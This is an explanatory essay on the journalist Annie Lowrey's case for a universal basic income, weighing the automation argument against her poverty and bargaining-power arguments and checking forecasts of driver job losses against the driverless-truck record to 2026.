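# Annie Lowrey on automation, AI job loss and the case for a universal basic income

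## What is the automation argument for a basic income, and how did Annie Lowrey come to write about it?

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment from the government to everyone, or to every adult. Recipients do not have to be poor, look for work or account for how they spend the money. Annie Lowrey, an economics journalist at *The Atlantic*, argued for one in her book *Give People Money* (2018). In KERA's *Three Things To Know About Universal Basic Income* (2018), the highlights of an interview on Texas public radio, she compared it to a Social Security payment, the American state pension, that goes to everybody. Her publisher, Penguin Random House, invited readers to imagine receiving $1,000 every month. As of 2026, no country pays a full UBI, one large enough to meet basic needs. Iran pays a smaller one, and Mongolia did from 2010 to 2012.

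A guaranteed minimum income is similar to a basic income but goes only to people who earn too little. In Spotlight on Poverty's *Exploring the Future of UBI*, a 2018 interview about her book, Lowrey gave the hypothetical example of someone whose income the tax code raises from $5,000 to $7,000. In her earliest article on the subject, she switched fairly freely between the two schemes.

### The argument in five steps

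Supporters defend a UBI on several grounds. One is the poverty argument, that cash reduces poverty whatever happens to the number of jobs. Another is the automation argument, that a country needs a UBI because machines will leave many people without paid work.

That condition is usually called technological unemployment, which means joblessness that arises when machines do work that employers used to pay people for. The New York Review of Books quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who described it as labour-saving discoveries "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". Keynes was writing while the mechanisation of American railways put nearly half a million people out of work. In 1935, President Roosevelt warned that the economy might never reabsorb everyone whom machines had displaced.

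Nobody in the 2010s laid the argument out very formally. Put together from the remarks of the technology executives Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and from Lowrey's own summary of the outlook in Silicon Valley, it runs roughly like this:

1. Machines take over tasks that employers now pay people to do.
2. New jobs appear too slowly, or in too small numbers, to make up for the lost ones.
3. Wages therefore stop reaching many households that have little else to live on.
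4. Output keeps growing, and the income from it goes to the people who own the machines.
5. The state must therefore pay everyone an income, and the new wealth makes that affordable.

The automation argument depends mostly on its claim about new jobs. *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love*, a July 2025 essay in The New Republic, questions this claim partly because new technology has generally created work as well as destroying it. The natural reply is that this time machines will be able to do the new jobs too, which would make history a poor guide. If they can't, the argument loses most of its force.

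The premises also don't establish that the income should go to everyone. Suppose a fifth of all workers lose their jobs for good. They would need an income, but longer unemployment benefits or a guaranteed minimum income could provide one without sending cheques to the other four fifths. An advocate can answer that paying everyone spares officials from working out who lost a job to a machine and who stopped looking. That's a fair point, but it concerns administration and would apply equally if jobs were plentiful.

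The New Republic essay notes that payments in trials usually top out at about $1,000 a month, which does not replace a wage. A person with no prospect of work would need much more than most people have in mind when they talk about a UBI. The essay also raises a political objection, that even if AI produces enormous wealth, somebody has to pass a law to share it out.

### Altman and Musk

Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, a California incubator for start-ups, before he ran OpenAI. In *Basic Income*, a blog post of 27 January, Altman (2016) advertised for a full-time researcher to lead a study that would give a group of Americans a basic income for five years. He was "fairly confident" that some version of the policy would arrive nationally "as technology continues to eliminate traditional jobs and massive new wealth gets created". He gave no unemployment figure and no date beyond "at some point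 in the future".

Much of Altman's post is about motivation and poverty rather than machines. He thought that in fifty years it would seem ridiculous that society had used the fear of hunger to motivate people. He also thought true equality of opportunity was impossible without some kind of guaranteed income, and he hoped for progress towards eliminating poverty. He wanted research to find out whether recipients would play video games or create things, and whether they would produce more economic value than they received. A trial can answer those questions, but it can't show whether the jobs are going to disappear, so even a very successful study would leave the central premise of the automation argument untested.

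The best-known estimate of job losses came from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Morris (2016), in *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income*, covered a CNBC interview in which Musk first linked automation to a basic income. Three months later, in February 2017, he predicted at the World Government Summit in Dubai that all vehicles would drive themselves within a couple of decades. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk worries about a future of dangerous robots and unemployable humans* (2017) quotes him as saying that twenty years was a short time in which to have "something like 12-15 percent of the workforce be unemployed". In context, the figure refers to driving jobs, not to the effect of AI as a whole on employment.

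The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2017) printed a longer passage from the same appearance, and it contains nearly the whole argument. Musk expected "fewer and fewer jobs that a robot cannot do better", extremely high output and very low prices for almost everything, and he concluded that some kind of UBI would be necessary. He did not discuss who would own the robots. He was also more tentative than the headlines suggested. He thought these things would probably happen but did not wish for them, and he made the policy conditional on his assessment being correct. *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (World Government Summit, 2017), the organisers' own account, includes his remark that people who get meaning from their jobs would pose a "much harder challenge" than the money.

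Neither man offered data or a model to support the claim that there would be too few new jobs. Both were extrapolating from what they saw their own industry building. They may have been well placed to judge what the machines would be able to do, but building software gives nobody special insight into how many new jobs an economy creates.

People were still making the argument in the mid-2020s. In 2024 Musk moved from a basic income to a "universal high income", as The New Republic recounts. In 2025 a founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work within thirty years, proposed UBI for the people who would lose their jobs to automation. Rogelberg (2026) reported in February, in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, that a British minister wanted a UBI to cushion job losses from AI.

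### Lowrey's route to the subject

Even when nearly everyone has a job, wages can be too low to support a household. Lowrey came to basic income through this problem, more than two years before Altman's post.

She joined *Slate* in 2010, wrote its Moneybox column, and then covered economic policy for *The New York Times*. In November 2013 the *Times* published her article "Switzerland's Proposal to Pay People for Being Alive". Swiss campaigners had tipped eight million coins, one for every citizen, outside the parliament in Bern and delivered 125,000 signatures, enough to force a referendum on a monthly income for all.

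In the text, which the website Artepolítica reposted in full, Lowrey wrote that the libertarian right and the liberal left in the United States were, oddly, converging on a basic income. Conservatives liked the idea of replacing hundreds of programmes, and the officials who run them, with one payment. Charles Murray of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had proposed $10,000 a year for any American over 21 who stayed out of jail. The left cared more about poverty and poor people's chances of moving up.

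She saw a "deeper, scarier reason" for the revival behind both: stagnant wages, high unemployment and millions of households with no real rise in earnings since the late 1980s. Her example was Nancy Salgado, who had worked at McDonald's for ten years and earned $8.25 an hour. When Salgado called the company's employee help line, the operator suggested food stamps and food banks. McDonald's had made $5.5 billion in profit the year before. Lowrey concluded that the United States already had a clumsy minimum income of sorts and might as well run it properly.

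The article does not mention robots. BIEN, which welcomed it at the time as favourable American coverage, also identified stagnant wages and persistent long-term unemployment as the problems Lowrey had in mind.

Lowrey first connected basic income with technology in "The Future of Not Working", which *The New York Times Magazine* published in February 2017, the year she moved to *The Atlantic*. Most of the article is about a village in western Kenya rather than the automation its title suggests. GiveDirectly, an American charity, had promised every registered resident of the village about $22 a month for twelve years. A few paragraphs in the middle discuss Silicon Valley's connection to the project, because technology money had paid for much of it.

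In those paragraphs, Lowrey mostly attributed the forecast to others. She wrote that "many technologists believe" an AI revolution could carry humanity into a "postwork future", and she introduced the mass unemployment and extreme inequality that might follow with the words "in this vision of the future". She also wrote, without any such attribution, that any job people can break down into discrete, repeatable tasks could be automated out of existence. She gave financial analytics, marketing and legal work as examples, all of them office jobs, five years before ChatGPT was released. It is hard to tell whether that claim was her own or still a summary of the technologists' views.

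*Give People Money* (Lowrey, 2018) followed in July 2018. It opens with automation, in a chapter called "The Ghost Trucks", and goes on to "Crummy Jobs", "A Sense of Purpose" and "The Poverty Hack". This order is weak evidence of what Lowrey thought most important, since authors often open with whatever readers are already talking about. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's profile, *Annie Lowrey*, describes her as a frequent guest on CNN, MSNBC and NPR, and in a run of interviews publicizing the book, people asked her about robots. She returned to the question in articles in 2023 and 2026, after the arrival of generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text, code and images.

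### Why Silicon Valley took up the idea

Lowrey attributes Silicon Valley's interest in UBI mostly to fear. She told Spotlight on Poverty that much of Silicon Valley was working on technology that could destroy a lot of jobs, and that the people doing it "got really afraid" of what would happen with "50 percent or even just 10 percent unemployment". They arrived at UBI because people would need something to live on.

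She was voicing their worry, and 10 percent unemployment is very different from 50 percent. The United States reached 10 percent in October 2009, after the financial crisis, and got through it with extended unemployment benefits and no basic income. Fifty percent would be about double the worst of the Great Depression. Musk's 12 to 15 percent is near the bottom of that range. It would be very painful, but existing kinds of policy could at least address it. The case for rebuilding the whole relation between work and income requires unemployment much closer to 50 percent.

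In the 2017 article, Lowrey called Silicon Valley's reasons for supporting a UBI "simultaneously generous and self-interested". The policy might help the industry as a "palliative for the societal turbulence its inventions might unleash". Technologists were proposing to ease the effects of displacement by paying the people they displaced, without proposing to reduce their number.

Lowrey talked to donors to GiveDirectly, which had raised $24 million for its basic-income project, some of it from founders of Facebook, Instagram and eBay. She gave the donors a good deal of credit. Many told her their interest was purely philanthropic, while others hoped to learn whether a UBI could work and to put a human face on it for the public. Lowrey also reported a speech that Altman gave in December 2016 at an anti-poverty event whose hosts included Stanford and the White House. He began with poverty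 but, in her telling, "veered back" to whether Silicon Valley was about to put the world out of work and, if so, whether it owed the world a solution.

Other writers were much less forgiving. In *Tech Firm's Push For Universal Basic Income Is Self-Serving*, Rushkoff (2017) recalled that a year earlier a technology conference would practically have laughed him off the stage for suggesting a UBI. He had thought the policy an obvious answer to automation, so he was objecting to its new supporters. The scholar Alondra Nelson, who helped draft the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told The New Republic in 2025 that people have dreamed for generations of a world without jobs, and that the difference now is how much money its promoters stand to make.

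Lowrey's milder reading fits what she had seen, since paying Kenyan villagers for twelve years would be an indirect way to buy off American truck drivers. But her evidence came from people who had already chosen to give money away, and they are probably not typical of the industry. She seems to have believed that the fear was sincere, which does not imply that she thought it was well founded.

Silicon Valley was also only one of three groups in the account that she gave Spotlight on Poverty of how she got interested. People in low-income countries saw UBI as a way to help the poor, and the far left in western Europe had taken it up as well. What caught her attention was that all three kinds of interest were peaking at once. (American libertarians, so prominent in her 2013 article, come up only later in the interview, as a group with doubtful political sway.)

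The anti-poverty case for a basic income did not depend on a forecast about robots. GiveDirectly's founders, Michael Faye and Paul Niehaus, became interested in cash while doing fieldwork as graduate students, when they saw that poor people valued money more than the bed nets and sports equipment that charities brought them. In Lowrey's 2013 article, the European campaigner Enno Schmidt, a German-born artist, talked about dignity and the freedom to work as one likes, and compared the cause to women's suffrage.

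Lowrey also knew the idea was old. She wrote in 2017 that it tends to resurface in periods of great economic upheaval. Thomas More suggested a version in 1516 for farmers who had lost the use of common land. In 1797 Thomas Paine wanted to compensate everyone for the same kind of loss, arguing that private landowners had taken what each person should have inherited.

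## Did Lowrey believe in 2018 that robots would take the jobs?

Lowrey believed that machines would put a lot of people out of work, and she said so in the opening pages of her book. But she did not think that mass joblessness had begun, or was near enough to be a good reason for a UBI. Someone who read only the start of chapter 1, "The Ghost Trucks", could easily think she did.

### The auto show and the drivers

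The chapter begins at the North American International Auto Show in Detroit, where Lowrey tried out a Ford truck whose cruise control could brake for pedestrians. Volkswagen was showing a concept minibus whose steering wheel retracted into the dashboard when the vehicle drove itself. The head of Waymo, Google's self-driving spin-off, said the price of a crucial sensor had fallen 90 percent from its original $75,000. Lowrey contrasts these advances with a race that the Pentagon's research agency announced in 2002, in which no driverless vehicle came close to finishing a 142-mile desert course.

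Most of these claims came from people who were selling cars. For the workers' side, Lowrey quotes Ken Smith, a union official in the Canadian oil sands, where driverless trucks were already replacing his members. Trucks "don't get pensions, they don't take vacations", he said. She sees the same threat to bus drivers, cab drivers, long-haul truckers and pizza deliverers, and cites an Obama White House estimate that self-driving vehicles could eliminate between 2.2 and 3.1 million jobs.

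Lowrey doesn't say how long those losses would take. The Journalist's Resource, a guide to research for reporters, puts the period at 15 years. At the top of the range, that is about 17,000 jobs a month, compared with the roughly 5.3 million people employers hired each month in 2017. The total at the top of the range is about 2 percent of all American jobs, well below Musk's 12 to 15 percent.

The estimate comes from the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). According to its summary, businesses that shrink or close eliminate about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses add slightly more. So ordinary turnover removes roughly three times as many jobs in one quarter as driverless vehicles would in 15 years. The White House team thought the economy could handle change on this scale unless the losses came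 very quickly or fell on occupations that people find hard to leave. Truck driving may well be one of those occupations, so there was good reason to worry about truckers even if there would be very little effect on the economy as a whole.

### "When", not whether

Walking around the show, Lowrey took it for granted that driverless cars and similar inventions would put people out of work. She wondered when it would happen and what would follow. The United States seemed to her "totally unprepared for a job-loss Armageddon". She wrote that a UBI offered a way to ensure livelihoods, sustain the middle class and guard against deprivation.

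Taken alone, this passage is the automation argument, in the first person and without the "many technologists believe" of her 2017 article. But Lowrey combines two different claims in it. The first, that machines will put some people out of work, is close to a truism, and she treats it as one. The car put the buggy driver and the farrier out of work, the robot did the same to the car worker, and technological unemployment is "a constant and a given". If it has been a constant since the invention of the plough, it is compatible with nearly everybody having a job. The second claim, of an Armageddon, would be true only if something new happened and the people who lost their jobs couldn't find others. The buggy driver is, if anything, evidence against that.

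Her other example is Michigan. In the 1950s, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler employed more than 400,000 people in the state. By the time she was writing, Michigan's whole car industry employed about 160,000. Because the earlier number covers only three companies, the comparison probably understates how far their employment fell. It is weak evidence of the cause, however, because Lowrey grants that offshoring and globalisation had "a major impact", calls advancing technology "pivotal" as well, and does not try to divide the loss between them. Moving a factory to Mexico can put as many people in Detroit out of work as installing robots, but only the jobs lost to robots support a forecast about automation. Michigan does show how badly a place can suffer when its main industry needs fewer people, even while the country as a whole adds jobs.

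The auto show and Detroit take up only the opening of a chapter that runs 24 pages in the edition whose contents Barnes & Noble lists. According to BIEN's review, Lowrey then covers the long history of people fearing machines and the reasons why AI might differ in kind from earlier inventions and lead to widespread joblessness. She presents technologists' views, including their description of a UBI as a "social vaccine for the 21st Century". She concludes that it is premature to discuss basic income in relation to a jobless future, and prefers to ask what it could do about existing problems.

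Her own wording is a little stronger. In *What Money Can Buy*, a review for The Nation, Covert (2018) quotes her as writing that the arguments for a UBI to ward off technological unemployment "felt hyperbolic—or at least premature—to me". Lowrey committed herself only to the milder criticism, that the technologists are wrong about the date, and left open whether they are exaggerating what will happen.

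That is consistent with "when" if "when" refers to people losing particular jobs and "premature" refers to a shortage of jobs in general. It is still a strange way for someone who finds the argument hyperbolic to open a book. She probably wanted readers to feel the fear before she told them that she did not fully share it.

### How to tell whether machines are replacing workers

In her Spotlight on Poverty interview, Lowrey said she doubted that mass replacement of workers was under way. If it were, she said, we would see "increased productivity plus rising unemployment plus rising GDP", and she did not think we did. She then asked how our idea of the government's duty would change "if we saw it in 50-100 years". The question was hypothetical, but its timescale suggests she did not expect the crisis within a decade.

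Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and it should rise when machines replace workers. If 100 people working the same hours make 1,000 units, each makes 10. If machines then take over the work of ten of them and total output stays the same, the remaining 90 make about 11.1 units each. In the last row of the table, the ten people instead find other, less productive jobs.

| | People in work | Total output | Output per worker | Unemployed |
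|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Ten lose their jobs and find no others | 90 | 1,000 | 11.1 | 10 |
| Ten lose their jobs and take new ones making 4 units each | 100 | 1,040 | 10.4 | 0 |

None of Lowrey's three signs is enough by itself to show that machines are taking jobs. Unemployment also rises in a recession, but then GDP falls. Productivity can grow quickly while almost everybody has work, as it did in the United States after the Second World War. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, notes that productivity growth has not historically come with higher unemployment. Machines become the obvious explanation only when output rises, each hour of work yields much more, and people still can't find jobs.

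In the 2010s, only GDP clearly matched the technologists' account. Productivity grew slowly, by roughly 1 percent a year. Unemployment fell from its post-crisis peak of 10 percent to about 4 percent when the book came out, and it was lower still by the end of 2019. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so it could in principle miss some displacement. But the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who had a job also rose over the decade.

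The productivity half of the test is less sensitive than it looks. Replacing a tenth of all workers with machines over ten years, as in the second row of the table, would add only about 1.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Musk's upper figure, 15 percent over twenty years, would add about 0.8 points. If the economy were otherwise growing slowly, either could happen without record productivity growth. Unemployment is much better evidence, because a government would almost certainly notice an extra tenth of its workforce looking for jobs.

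The last row of the table shows how the test can miss displacement. Ten people have lost their jobs to machines and ended up in worse ones, yet nobody is unemployed and productivity has risen by only 4 percent. In his lecture *Capitalism In The Age Of Robots*, the former British financial regulator Adair Turner thought that machines would eventually do almost all work ("when, not if", in his phrase too), and that there was nothing inexplicable about computers being everywhere except in the productivity statistics. On a view like his, slow productivity growth is poor evidence that automation has stalled. Lowrey's test can detect mass unemployment caused by machines, but it can't rule out that machines are pushing people into low-paid work.

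### The economists' objection

Economists had been using productivity figures against the automation argument for some years. In June 2015 the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington (CEPR, 2015) criticised an *Atlantic* article about the basic-income movement for assuming that robots were already taking jobs. The article appeared two years before Lowrey joined the magazine. CEPR argued that if robots were taking jobs, productivity growth should have increased dramatically. It had averaged 1.3 percent a year over the previous ten years, compared with 3.0 percent between 1947 and early 1973. Productivity in grocery stores had hardly changed since about 2005, although many grocers had installed automated checkouts, and productivity in restaurants had recently fallen.

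"Dramatically" is too strong, because an extra 1.1 points a year would have raised growth from 1.3 to 2.4 percent, still below the post-war rate. But the figures make it very hard to blame robots for the weak labour market of the early 2010s.

Others went further and said that the country needed more automation. Jason Furman, who had signed the White House report as chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, later argued that the problem was "too little automation", because output per hour was growing very slowly. The journalist Ezra Klein, who is married to Lowrey, called himself a doubter of "automation apocalypse theories" for the same reason.

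In The Week's *The overhyped fantasy of basic income vs. robots* (2016), the labour economist David Autor complained that journalists and expert commentators overstate how far machines substitute for people and ignore how far they complement them. A machine that does part of a job can make the rest of the job more valuable, which raises earnings and the demand for skilled workers. Autor blamed the poor job market of the 2000s on the bursting of the dot-com and housing bubbles, the financial crisis and competition from China.

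This matters for the frightening estimates of the time because most jobs consist of many tasks. A much-cited Oxford study put 47 percent of American employment at risk by asking which occupations machines could take over. When researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked at the tasks within each job, they found only 9 percent of jobs highly automatable. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that existing technology could automate 45 percent of tasks but fewer than 5 percent of whole occupations. As The Week points out, all of these are estimates of what is technically possible, and they leave out the jobs that new technology creates. *Don't Fear the Robots* (2018) adds that the amount of work available is not fixed, so a machine that does some of it need not leave less for people.

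Lowrey's position already accounts for CEPR's objection. She applied the same test and reached the same result, so it would be unfair to cite productivity statistics against her as though she had overlooked them. She also left open the possibility that robots would take jobs later, and the statistics can't rule that out because they describe the recent past and provide little evidence about machines not yet in use.

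Autor's objection is harder for Lowrey to reconcile with her position because it concerns how machines affect the demand for labour rather than the timing. If he is right, and remains right as machines improve, the argument for a UBI to ward off joblessness is mistaken, not just early. The phrase "hyperbolic—or at least premature" leaves both possibilities open. Her book did not have to settle the question, because she recommended a UBI for problems that already existed.

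### What reviewers took her to believe

Reviewers gave very different accounts of Lowrey's view of robots. The headline of the Washington Free Beacon's review, *A Case for UBI*, includes the phrase "Combating the Robot Workforce", which makes the book sound like a response to automation. But the conservative reviewer, Robert VerBruggen of *National Review*, found the automation argument more convincing than Lowrey did. He makes his own prediction that a robot will eventually do "just about anything a person can do, and cheaply", and thinks a UBI will probably be necessary then. He describes Lowrey's case for paying Americans now as a set of standard liberal criticisms of the welfare state, and he rejects it.

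Covert compared Lowrey with two other supporters of cash payments, the former union president Andy Stern and the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, and praised her for making many of the same arguments "without hyperventilating" about technology. The *Wall Street Journal* drew a similar contrast in its joint review of Lowrey's book and one by the entrepreneur Andrew Yang. The opening, which the Center for Jobs reposted in 2026 as *‘Give People Money’ and ‘The War on Normal People’ Review*, describes Lowrey's book as the general progressive case for a UBI as "a new link in the safety net". It attributes the idea of a jobless future to Yang.

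By contrast, The New Republic's *Money for Nothing* includes the phrase "When the robots come, as Lowrey believes they will", which is a fair summary of what she wrote about Detroit. The same reviewer calls her endorsement of UBI "measured" and "centrist", and describes her as concerned mainly with some of the world's poorest people, who would suffer most if machines took over menial work. Lowrey did expect the robots to come, but Covert was right that she did not rest her case on them, and the Free Beacon's headline is misleading.

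### What happened to the truck drivers

Lowrey wrote that cars, trucks and taxis might "soon enough" operate without a driver in the vehicle, and by late 2026 some do. Mogg (2026), in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, notes that some of the autonomous trucks on public roads in Texas have no backup driver. Herger (2026), in *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45*, finds that driverless taxis are slowly becoming commonplace but driverless trucks are "still a rarity".

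Aurora is the leading driverless-truck company. Its vehicles had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton (2026) in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*. A long-haul driver covers about 100,000 miles a year, so that is four or five drivers' work for a year. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance portal CFi.CN, reports that Aurora took in $2 million and lost $270 million in the second quarter, and that it planned to have 200 driverless trucks running by the end of 2026. Its rival Kodiak still had a safety observer in the cab in September and planned to remove the observer by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026).

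Even if each of Aurora's 200 trucks ran day and night and did the work of three people, that would amount to 600 jobs, compared with about 3.5 million truck, bus and taxi drivers in the United States in 2015. Before the driverless trucks arrived, the number of jobs for drivers of heavy trucks rose from about 1.9 million in 2016 to about 2.2 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Paxton writes that it is getting harder to hire drivers despite good wages, because the hours are long and the work is hard. Some of the first driverless trucks may therefore fill vacancies instead of replacing drivers.

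The White House forecast runs until about 2031, so it has not yet failed. Production is also picking up after a few years in which many self-driving truck companies folded. Aurora's manufacturing partner Roush aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, as FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports, and the haulage company Hirschbach has agreed to take 500. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) adds that Volvo and its partners have launched a service in Texas. But five years at 1,000 trucks a year would put only 5,000 on the road. To threaten even 2.2 million jobs, the lower figure, by 2031, the industry would have to grow several hundredfold, or driverless taxis and delivery vans would have to account for most of the losses.

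## Why does she favour cash even if the jobs remain?

In a July 2018 U.S. News interview, published by WTOP as *How Universal Basic Income Could Change Your Job*, Lowrey called a world with little demand for human work a "prospective, dreamy, sci-fi thing". She thought a UBI was "more urgent now". Unemployment was low, and the United States had more vacancies than unemployed people for the first time on record, but she thought too few jobs paid properly and came with insurance or other protections.

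### Crummy jobs

The second chapter of Lowrey's book, "Crummy Jobs", is about precarious work, meaning work with unstable hours, low pay or few protections. She profiles the Ortiz family of Houston, whose working-age members all had jobs in fast food or other restaurants but together did not earn enough to keep the household going. In Pittsburgh she interviewed Uber drivers who described making as little as $3 an hour after expenses. They had no benefits because Uber did not class them as employees.

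Lowrey attributes stagnant pay mostly to causes other than automation. Competition from Chinese imports eliminated factory jobs across the Rust Belt, an episode economists call the China Shock. Union membership in private companies fell from one worker in three in the 1950s to one in twenty. Inflation reduced the real value of the minimum wage, and mergers left workers with fewer employers to choose from.

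A monthly cheque would not reverse any of this. In *Who Really Stands to Win from Universal Basic Income?*, a *New Yorker* review of the book, Heller (2018) objects that raising the minimum income would not change the foundations of inequality. Lowrey would probably not dispute that. She told U.S. News that a higher minimum wage, paid family leave or compulsory health cover could also strengthen workers' position, and described a UBI as "another tool". Unlike the minimum wage, though, a UBI would reach the Uber drivers.

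### Refusing a bad job

Lowrey's main claim about work is that a guaranteed payment lets people turn down bad jobs. In KERA's *What would happen if all Americans were guaranteed a monthly income*, she imagines someone offering a worker $8 an hour to handle toxic materials. A worker who already receives $1,000 a month refuses and looks for a better job. If enough people do the same, employers have to raise pay or improve conditions. A regular payment would also cover shortfalls for people whose hours change from week to week.

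Suppose a single worker earns $1,300 a month, spends $1,200 on essentials and has $500 saved. She wants to quit and look for a better job. Americans who leave a job voluntarily usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so she has to live on her savings and whatever the government pays everyone. The table compares her with a mother of two whose essentials cost $2,500 a month. The figures are invented to show what a worker's ability to quit depends on.

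| | Monthly payment | Monthly shortfall after quitting | How long $500 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single worker, no UBI | $0 | $1,200 | 13 days |
| Single worker, UBI | $1,000 | $200 | 2½ months |
| Mother of two, no UBI | $0 | $2,500 | 6 days |
| Mother of two, UBI for adults only | $1,000 | $1,500 | 10 days |
| Mother of two, UBI for children too | $3,000 | None | Indefinitely |

Covert argues that $1,000 a month is far too little to let anyone quit an exploitative job. At $12,000 a year, it would leave even a single person just under the federal poverty line. This objection would be decisive if the worker had to live on the payment permanently. But she only has to get from one job to the next, and having two and a half months instead of 13 days to do that makes a large difference.

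Covert's objection is much stronger for parents. She cites a calculation by the law professor Daniel Hemel that if a scheme paid only adults, a single parent of two would still have to work at least 32 hours a week to get above the poverty line. Lowrey's position on children is a little unclear. Her cost estimate for a UBI covers every American, but in interviews she said people usually have adults in mind and are still debating whether to include children. Leaving children out would cut the annual cost from $3.9 trillion to about $3 trillion, but it would also remove most of the bargaining power a UBI is supposed to give single mothers.

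Being able to quit is also more useful when there is a better job to go to. Covert would therefore add a federal jobs guarantee, under which the government employs anyone who wants work at decent pay. Lowrey wrote that such a programme "might be a nightmare to run". Recent experience partly supports Covert. In an interview with Chicago Booth, the economist Arin Dube says that pay rose sharply at the bottom of the American labour market after the pandemic, almost entirely because workers quit for somewhat better-paid jobs. This supports Lowrey's idea that low-paid workers gain when they can leave, although it also means her 2018 picture of stagnant wages was soon out of date. But Dube credits a shortage of workers. The government cheques that most households received in 2020 and 2021 may also have helped, though it is hard to say how much.

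### Could employers simply pay less?

Lowrey herself raises the objection that a UBI is a subsidy to bad employers. An employer could tell a worker who receives $1,000 a month that he is cutting her wages by $750, since she will still come out ahead.

Before the UBI, the single worker would lose $1,300 a month by quitting. After the UBI and the pay cut, she has $1,550 a month, but only $550 of it comes from the job, and she keeps the other $1,000 if she quits. So the employer is offering her less than half as much for the same work, when she can better afford to refuse it. If other employers need staff, one of them will offer her more. The cut would last only if she had nowhere else to go, which is a real possibility in a town with one large employer.

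The objection is stronger against payments that people lose when they stop working. The main American example is the earned income tax credit (EITC), which tops up low earnings through the tax system. As the economist Maximilian Kasy explains, people with no earnings get nothing from it, and at very low earnings each extra dollar of pay raises take-home income by more than a dollar. This encourages people to take jobs, including bad ones, and the added competition can hold wages down.

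Heller's precedent is Speenhamland, an English system of poor relief that began in 1795. Parishes topped up household incomes to a level that depended on the price of bread, and Karl Marx later accused the system of keeping wages low. The analogy is weaker than it looks. If a farmer cut a labourer's pay, the parish made up the difference, so neither man had much reason to mind. A UBI stays the same when wages fall, and the worker bears the whole loss. Speenhamland is closer to a guaranteed minimum income, and so it is a fairer warning about the cheaper alternatives to a UBI that Lowrey also likes. (Heller himself notes that wages were nearly as low before the system began.)

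He has a better point about jobs that people want for reasons besides the money. Publishing houses and other prestigious employers already pay beginners badly because ambitious people put up with it. A UBI would make low pay easier to accept, so pay could fall further. Lowrey's mechanism works best for unpleasant jobs that somebody has to do.

### The poverty argument

Lowrey thought reducing poverty was a better reason for a UBI than bargaining power. She told Spotlight on Poverty that many people came to the idea because they worried about the future of work, but that universal programmes could be great for reducing poverty. "That's where I think the soundest argument is", she said.

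Lowrey favours cash partly because it would reduce poverty. About 41 million Americans lived below the poverty line in 2016, and $12,000 a year each would lift many of them over it. She also argues that existing programmes do a poor job of reaching the people they are for. In Maine, she met Sandy J. Bishop, who had spent 247 days in a homeless shelter after a series of setbacks. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, she met a family that received two of the six food rations the government owed it.

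The difficulty is the cost of $3.9 trillion a year, which Heller notes was close to all federal spending at the time. Lowrey lists possible taxes on carbon, financial transactions, consumption and high incomes, but Heller complains that she declines to specify most of her numbers and finds her "curiously sanguine" about costs. Lowrey calls the question "more a matter of will than of mathematics" and points out that nobody paid for the Bush tax cuts or the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan either.

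The headline figure overstates the burden because well-paid households would return much of their UBI in tax. But Lowrey told U.S. News that the cost would probably still run to trillions after deducting the programmes a UBI might replace. Past tax cuts and wars are a poor comparison because a UBI would cost that much every year, indefinitely, and Heller is right that Lowrey is too relaxed about the cost.

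Abolishing other benefits would not fund a UBI either. Charles Murray's plan would pay $833 a month, but Lowrey found that scrapping every programme exclusively for people on low incomes would free only about $1,582 per person per year, or $132 a month. Street Roots, a Portland newspaper, quotes her warning that even some progressive versions of a UBI might do little to reduce poverty.

The poverty argument is a strong case for giving people cash, but a fairly weak one for giving it to everyone. In her book, Lowrey suggests that a negative income tax, a form of guaranteed minimum income, could cost as little as $200 billion a year, about a twentieth of the price of the UBI. If the goal is to end poverty, it is hard to see why the government should spend twenty times as much. Lowrey partly concedes this. She told Spotlight on Poverty that a universal payment isn't progressive, and after her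 reporting in India she concluded that expanding good existing programmes might work better than replacing them.

### Care, race and conditions

Lowrey wants the payment to be universal and unconditional mostly because of what happens when governments decide who deserves help. Caring for a baby or a dying parent is work, she argues, but it earns nothing and doesn't appear in economic statistics, and women do most of it. Roxana Giron, a home health aide in Las Vegas, earned about $10 an hour looking after three elderly clients while also caring for two severely disabled daughters. Parents on American cash welfare are expected to take jobs. A UBI would let some of them stay at home or pay for childcare.

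Lowrey says a UBI would compensate carers "on a philosophical level". In practice, a brother who never visits his mother would receive the same amount as the sister who nurses her. The payment would give people more freedom to care for others without rewarding them for doing so.

Her example on race is Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main American cash welfare programme, which lets states set many of the rules. She told Spotlight on Poverty that states with a larger share of African Americans often set more requirements and pay lower benefits. As far back as 1935, the Social Security Act left out farm and domestic workers, and with them two thirds of Black workers in the South. A national payment with one rate and no conditions would give officials much less room to discriminate.

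Covert doubts that equal payments can narrow racial gaps. Before taxes, they would leave the income gap unchanged in dollars but narrow it proportionally, since $12,000 would raise a $40,000 income by 30 percent and an $80,000 income by 15 percent. They would do little about the wealth gap. Lowrey puts the median white family's wealth at twelve times the median Black family's.

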